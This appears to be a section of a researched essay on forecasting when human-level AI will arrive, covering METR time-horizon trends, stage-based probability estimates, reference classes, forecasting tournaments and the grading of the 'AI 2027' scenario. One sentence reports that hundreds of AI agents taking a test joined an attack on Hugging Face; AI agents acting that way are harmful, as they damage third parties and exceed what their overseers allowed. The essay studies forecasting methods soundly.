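People who accept the same measurements can still disagree by more than two years about the last column, depending on whether they extrapolate from a long record or a recent one. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, if someone extends two years of data four years ahead, uncertainty about the rate (t²/m = 8) contributes twice as much variance as future shocks (t = 4). With seven years of data, it contributes only about half as much as the shocks. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts did better with longer records, which favours the slower trend. However, that result depends on rates staying much the same, and AI progress may have sped up in 2024. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about 128 days, for METR's 80% horizon, which lies between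 the extremes.

METR also found a problem with its own calculations, and in March 2026 it published a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, which sets the trend back by a month at the fastest rate. If the correction affected only the newest models, it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time to about 93 days. The choice of starting year affects the doubling time much more.

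METR had a worse problem that spring because it no longer had enough long tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. When it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours. A horizon of 16 hours would be close to all three trends, but 50 hours would be far above even the fastest. METR can't tell which is closer to the true figure, because it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June it described its latest figures as not robust, and it seems to have published no newer time horizon by early October 2026. METR could write longer tasks, but timing people on a month-long task would require paying each of them for a month.

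The trend therefore became hardest to check when its predictions became most interesting. The dates in the table are extrapolated from the last point METR could measure with any confidence, and measuring newer models on the same tasks can't yet confirm them.

Even a reliable horizon of 2,000 hours would not show that AI had reached human level, because a test needs tasks with clear goals and scorable results. An employee on a year-long project often has to work out the goal, persuade colleagues, and notice when circumstances have changed. A model might be able to do a year's worth of well-defined programming before it could do a month of this less defined work. It might also transform AI research without being able to do most other jobs, which was Cotra's reason for moving her date earlier.

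### Breaks, harms and reactions

Farmer and Lafond's data include several abrupt breaks in trend, so their margins of error allow for breaks of ordinary size. Applying those margins to AI assumes that any break will resemble past ones in chemicals, chips and solar panels. An intelligence explosion would not resemble them, because the people whose work produced the trend would no longer be doing the research.

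Growth can also level off after looking exponential at first, and early data give little indication of where the ceiling is. Standard methods of fitting an S-shaped curve tend to put the ceiling too low, even after the technology has completed 30% of its growth. Forecasters may therefore read too much into a small slowdown in AI progress and expect it to level off soon, or ignore a real slowdown and expect progress to continue.

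Extrapolating a trend also doesn't show what harm a technology will do. In 1960 an economist could have projected the output of CFCs quite well without learning that they would damage the ozone layer. Similarly, METR's trend gave people good reason to expect agents that could carry out longer hacking tasks, but they could not have predicted from it that hundreds of agents taking a test would join an attack on Hugging Face.

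People's reactions to a technology can also change its trend. Farmer and Lafond note that making power stations cleaner and safer has affected the cost of coal and nuclear power. Climate policy may have lowered the cost of renewable energy. A forecast of dangerous AI could even turn out wrong because governments responded to it by restricting the largest training runs.

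## Methods that organise judgement

METR's curves don't extend to human-level AI, so anyone estimating a date for it has to add judgement. Forecasters can organise that judgement by splitting a question into stages, starting from comparable past cases, averaging many people's answers, or writing a scenario with dates that others can check. People have tested some of these methods, but mostly on questions whose answers would be known much sooner.

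### Splitting a forecast into stages

If an event requires ten other things to happen first, a forecaster can estimate the chance of each and multiply them. If one forecaster gives each stage a 60% chance and another gives each 80%, their final estimates are 0.6% and 10.7%, which differ by a factor of almost 18.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of human labour. Each probability below assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded.

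| Stage, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Industry produces enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
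| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had won a top prize in a technology forecasting tournament, so this low estimate came from an insider. He and Allyn-Feuer admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The probabilities would have to average about 79% for the result to reach even 10%, and theirs average about 58%.

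The method goes wrong if the forecaster forgets that the stages depend on one another. Suppose AI is equally likely to be an easy problem, where each of ten stages has a 90% chance of success, or a hard one, where each has a 30% chance. Each stage considered alone then has a 60% chance. Treating the stages as independent gives a 0.6% chance of passing all ten, but the correct figure is 17%. Each success is evidence that the problem is easy, so the chance of passing the next stage rises from 60% to 75% after one success and 84% after two.

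Nate Silver seems to have made this mistake in August 2015, when he listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of clearing each hurdle gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, and he cleared all six. One surprise can't refute a 2% forecast, but the hurdles clearly weren't independent, since the voters who got him past the early ones still supported him at the later ones.

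Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for dependence. They assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than today, and would also face a higher risk of war and regulation. But it is hard to imagine nine successes vividly enough to judge the tenth, so their estimates may still be too low.

Multiplying stages also gives the chance of only one route. The contest's definition required robots, low running costs and mass production, but an AI could automate AI research without any of them. Leaving out those three stages raises the product to about 9%, which is only a rough figure because the other probabilities would change too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that cost would not matter to an AI that needed to perform a destructive feat only once. The 0.4% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of dangerous AI by 2043.

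The essay's main strength is that readers can see which number matters most. The 16% for running costs rests on an estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, from which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. The estimate of 10¹⁵ that appears in discussions of Cotra's model would remove that gap, so a reader who doubts the 0.4% can start by checking the brain estimate.

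### Choosing a reference class

The 95% probability that no depression delays AGI past 2043 is based partly on how often depressions have happened. If a severe depression happens once every 200 years, there is about a 10% chance of one in 20 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043, which gives a 5% chance of that delay. Few people would object to using past depressions as the reference class, but forecasts of AGI itself can give almost any answer depending on the class chosen.

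| Reference class | What it suggests about human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 "very likely" innovations | about 45% within 33 years |
| Past forecasts of human-level AI | every one whose date has passed was wrong |
| Years of AI research so far | about 25% by 2050 |
| Early forecasts of AI milestones such as chess | it comes, but 25 to 30 years late |
| Economic transitions, counted by years | under 0.1% a century |
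| Economic transitions, counted by growth | it is roughly due |

The 25% comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which here uses only the number of years without success. After *n* such years, the chance of success in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). AI research began in earnest in 1956, so *n* is 70. For a forecast to 2050, *m* is 24, and the chance is 24/95, or about 25%. The calculation doesn't account for progress in AI over those 70 years.

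Past forecasts of human-level AI will look hopeless until it exists. If we also count forecasts of narrower goals that people have since reached, such as Herbert Simon's prediction that a computer would become chess champion, the lesson is that these predictions come true late rather than that they fail.

The last two rows use the same two events, the beginnings of farming and of industry. Measured in years, two transitions in the roughly 300,000 years of our species make a third in any given century very unlikely. But Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and has doubled about every fifteen years under industry. Measured in doublings, the industrial era has already lasted about as long as the farming era did. The data don't show which measure is right, and two events are too few to support much confidence in either.

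*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined old forecasts of which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Three did so between 1988 and 2022, about 1.5% of the world's countries. The rate was 12% over 25 years among the countries the researchers had picked as candidates because they had a weapons programme, had once had one or could plausibly start one. Both figures are correct, but the 12% rate is much more useful for a forecast about Pakistan, and the 1.5% rate for one about Iceland.

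A good reference class groups cases by features that people already had reason to think mattered, and a forecaster should choose it before seeing what answer it gives. There is no agreement on which features matter for AI, so it is sensible to try several classes and use the spread of their answers to judge how uncertain the starting point is. The forecaster can then adjust for what is known about AI. This can be worthwhile, since specialists in Tetlock's study beat the base rate for nuclear weapons even though the researchers had calculated that rate with hindsight.

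### Combining forecasters

In Philip Tetlock's large study of political forecasts, published in 2005, experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. Most of the questions covered five years or less, but Tetlock also collected 25-year forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The last of these came due in 2022.

Specialists in nuclear weapons predicted which countries would acquire them better than other forecasters did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). When specialists thought a country more likely than not to acquire them, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists and non-specialists did about equally well at predicting whether borders would change, scoring 0.097 and 0.092. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew two and a half times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons.

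A likely reason is that a weapons programme takes years and leaves signs that specialists can recognise, whereas one war can move a border. Building advanced AI also leaves signs, such as data centres, but no country or company has yet reached superintelligence, so nobody has been able to observe which signs come before it.

This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast 25 years ahead, and it is fairly weak. Only 15 of the participants counted as nuclear specialists, they spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history.

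They also found that averaging many people's forecasts beat most of the individuals, and that it helped most at 25 years, where random error was largest. The second improvement they found was to add up risk over time correctly. A steady 1% annual risk comes to 63% over a century, and a steady 10% risk every five years comes to 41% over 25 years. Most people who saw an appreciable risk in the first five years raised their estimates too little for later years.

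The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about extinction, applied these ideas to AI and other threats. Its organisers rewarded the 169 participants for sharing their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

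By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions could be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts badly underestimated AI progress. Across three AI benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the gold-medal performance alone, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

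The four results were not independent, because they all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. If they had been independent, they would be about 65 times more probable on the experts' forecasts than on the superforecasters'. Treating them as a single event, with the average probabilities, gives a ratio of about 2.5, which is a modest reason to prefer the experts on the speed of AI.

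The forecasters overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making hydrogen with renewable electricity, so they were not simply too cautious about technology. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group was less accurate than two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

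### Dates that keep moving

Averaging people's answers removes random mistakes but keeps the ones they share, and it can't help if they are answering different questions. AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by about 2060 in 2022, and by 2047 in 2023. But the equivalent date for every *occupation* in the 2023 survey was 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first, but it is 69 years later. Many of the respondents can't have had a settled view for the survey to measure.

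At the end of 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI was about 2031. By February 2026 it had moved later, to 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), and in July it was October 2032. To count as general AI, a system must be able to assemble a model car and pass tests of knowledge and conversation.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel on AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The panel's definition requires the AI to outdo nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is demanding in a different way from Metaculus's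 definition. The panel's and Metaculus's forecasts are nearly two decades apart, which must be partly because the definitions differ and partly because different people answer.

Forecasts should move when evidence arrives, so moving dates do not show that the forecasters know nothing, though people often treat them that way. A date that moves in both directions is a better sign than one that always slips, like Kurzweil's for life expectancy. A change that an observer could have predicted is a warning sign. In the survey, the date came forward 13 years in the year after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that many researchers had paid little attention to earlier progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who brought their dates forward after a METR report later in 2026 should have done so months before, because the companies had already described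 how fast they were moving.

### Scenarios with dates that others can check

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, published a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right. The exceptions included American limits on chip exports to China, which he predicted for 2024, and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy, which he predicted for 2025. Both happened in 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that didn't come. The post's writer was helping Kokotajlo with his next scenario, so he was not a neutral judge.

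Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published that scenario, "AI 2027", in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates first its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. The detail makes the story less likely to be true, but it gives people something definite to test. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction", according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), but it does contain numbers with dates attached.

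In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project graded those numbers from its own scenario. For each quantity, it divided the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace, and it concluded that progress overall was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

The 65% depends on how they combined the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly as expected. To stop these from dominating, they averaged within each category before averaging the categories. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They led with a figure that made their scenario look worse, which counts in their favour. In July 2026, they revised the estimate towards 75%.

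The events forecast for 2027 begin 21 months after publication and end 33 months after it. At 65% of the forecast speed, they would run from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to December 2028. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they put the events somewhat later still, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

An overall pace also hides large differences between individual predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. In September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion, already above the scenario's $55 billion for the end of that year. But AI had sped up AI research much less than the scenario assumed. The whole scenario depends on that acceleration and would go off track without it, however high revenue rose.

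Even so, the low score for AI research is partly due to an incorrect starting point. The AI Futures Project says it overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, because METR hadn't yet published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. An error also affected the comparison for METR's time horizons. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on the project's original graph, but that graph was wrong, and progress was at 104% of the pace in a central version of the project's model.

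A faulty benchmark affected another prediction. In the scenario, AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that at least 59% of the 138 problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that hadn't seen the answers would have struggled to score above 84%.

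Authors who grade their own forecasts honestly can still be too generous where there are no numbers to check. These authors gave themselves little credit for describing what was already true in April 2025, but they counted the spread of coding agents as a success in spirit, even though the scenario said people would use them through Slack or Teams and few did. It would be better if someone else graded the forecasts, using rules fixed before the results were known. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, an outsider's grading of a different AI scenario, partly meets this standard by stating what would make its author change the grades.

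### From next year to the next half-century

If people who forecast the next year well also forecast the distant future well, one could use short-range questions to decide whom to believe about a singularity. The evidence that they do is poor. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 scored questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so choosing the most accurate forecasters would not have settled the argument. Short-range skill may still be useful at long range, since nobody knows yet which of those views is right.

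Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, whose median forecast was close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they expected a best score of 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. They were much less accurate on the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, about three times the actual share. Respondents who thought machines would surpass workers at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

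That makes sense if the two groups agree about next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean. One person may think a machine that passes every programming test can almost do a programmer's job, while another may think the job is mostly work the tests don't measure. More accurate forecasts of the scores won't settle their disagreement.

Tetlock's study is the only one of these that followed forecasts for 25 years, and its result is more encouraging. Accuracy declined more slowly for forecasts about nuclear weapons, where specialists had an advantage, than for forecasts about borders, where they had none. This suggests that knowledge of a subject keeps some of its value for decades as long as the causes stay the same, but an intelligence explosion would change them.

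Another method is to look for short-range questions whose answers should change people's long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt with 22 people in two groups. One group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their views closer. One of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

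The two groups disagreed much less about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%, with severe harm defined more broadly than catastrophe. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed. Evidence from the next decade should help resolve it, even if no single question helps much.

### Getting people to name what they have missed

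None of these methods does much about omissions, because a tournament can score only the questions that somebody thought to ask. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed how easily people overlook what is missing from a list. They gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be to blame. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Others saw a version without several major causes and should have put about 47% there, but they put only 14%. Professional mechanics did little better.

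The same thing could easily happen with a list of dangers from AI. A reader of a careful list of ten may give too little weight to "something else", and people will be less likely to wonder what is missing as the list looks more thorough. A forecaster can partly correct for this by asking how often past harms appeared on lists made before they occurred, though the CFC case suggests that even good chemists may have left out the most important harm.

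Asking people open questions before showing them any list prevents the list from influencing their answers. The Delphi technique often begins this way. Participants answer separately, organisers combine the answers and send them back, and participants then rate them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used it in 2020 to choose research questions about AI forecasting. They set no length limit on the first answers and asked directly for important topics that others were neglecting. But only 15 of the 32 invited experts took part, and a danger that none of the 15 had thought of could not appear in the second round.

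In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. A 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington gives this method some support. People came up with more reasons for an event when they were told it had certainly happened than when it was only possible. But the extra reasons weren't necessarily better, and the experiment didn't test whether people were more likely to name the true cause of a later failure.

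Red-teaming, in which a separate group tries to break a system or a plan, can find faults its designers never considered. It works best on a system that exists, because the group can test its attacks. With a machine nobody has built, the group can only imagine the attacks and their results.

The scoring rule also affects forecasters' incentives. Nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study put the risk of nuclear war over ten years at 5%, against 13% for the other forecasters, and scored better because there was no war. They would have scored worse if there had been one. For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues suggest using a logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln *p* when an event given probability *p* happens. The Brier penalty for missing a disaster can never exceed 1, so it is barely higher for a forecast of 0.1% than for one of 1%, whereas the logarithmic penalty rises from 4.6 to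 6.9. That would discourage forecasters from dismissing a danger on the list, but it still wouldn't penalise them for missing a danger that wasn't on it.

A direct test of these techniques would be simple to design. Several groups could each use a different technique to list the harms they expect from AI over the next five years. Independent judges could later count how many of the harms that happened were on each list. They would also have to count the listed harms that didn't happen, because otherwise a group could score well just by listing more harms. Nobody seems to have run such a test on AI, so the case for any of these techniques still rests on experiments about cars and imagined events.
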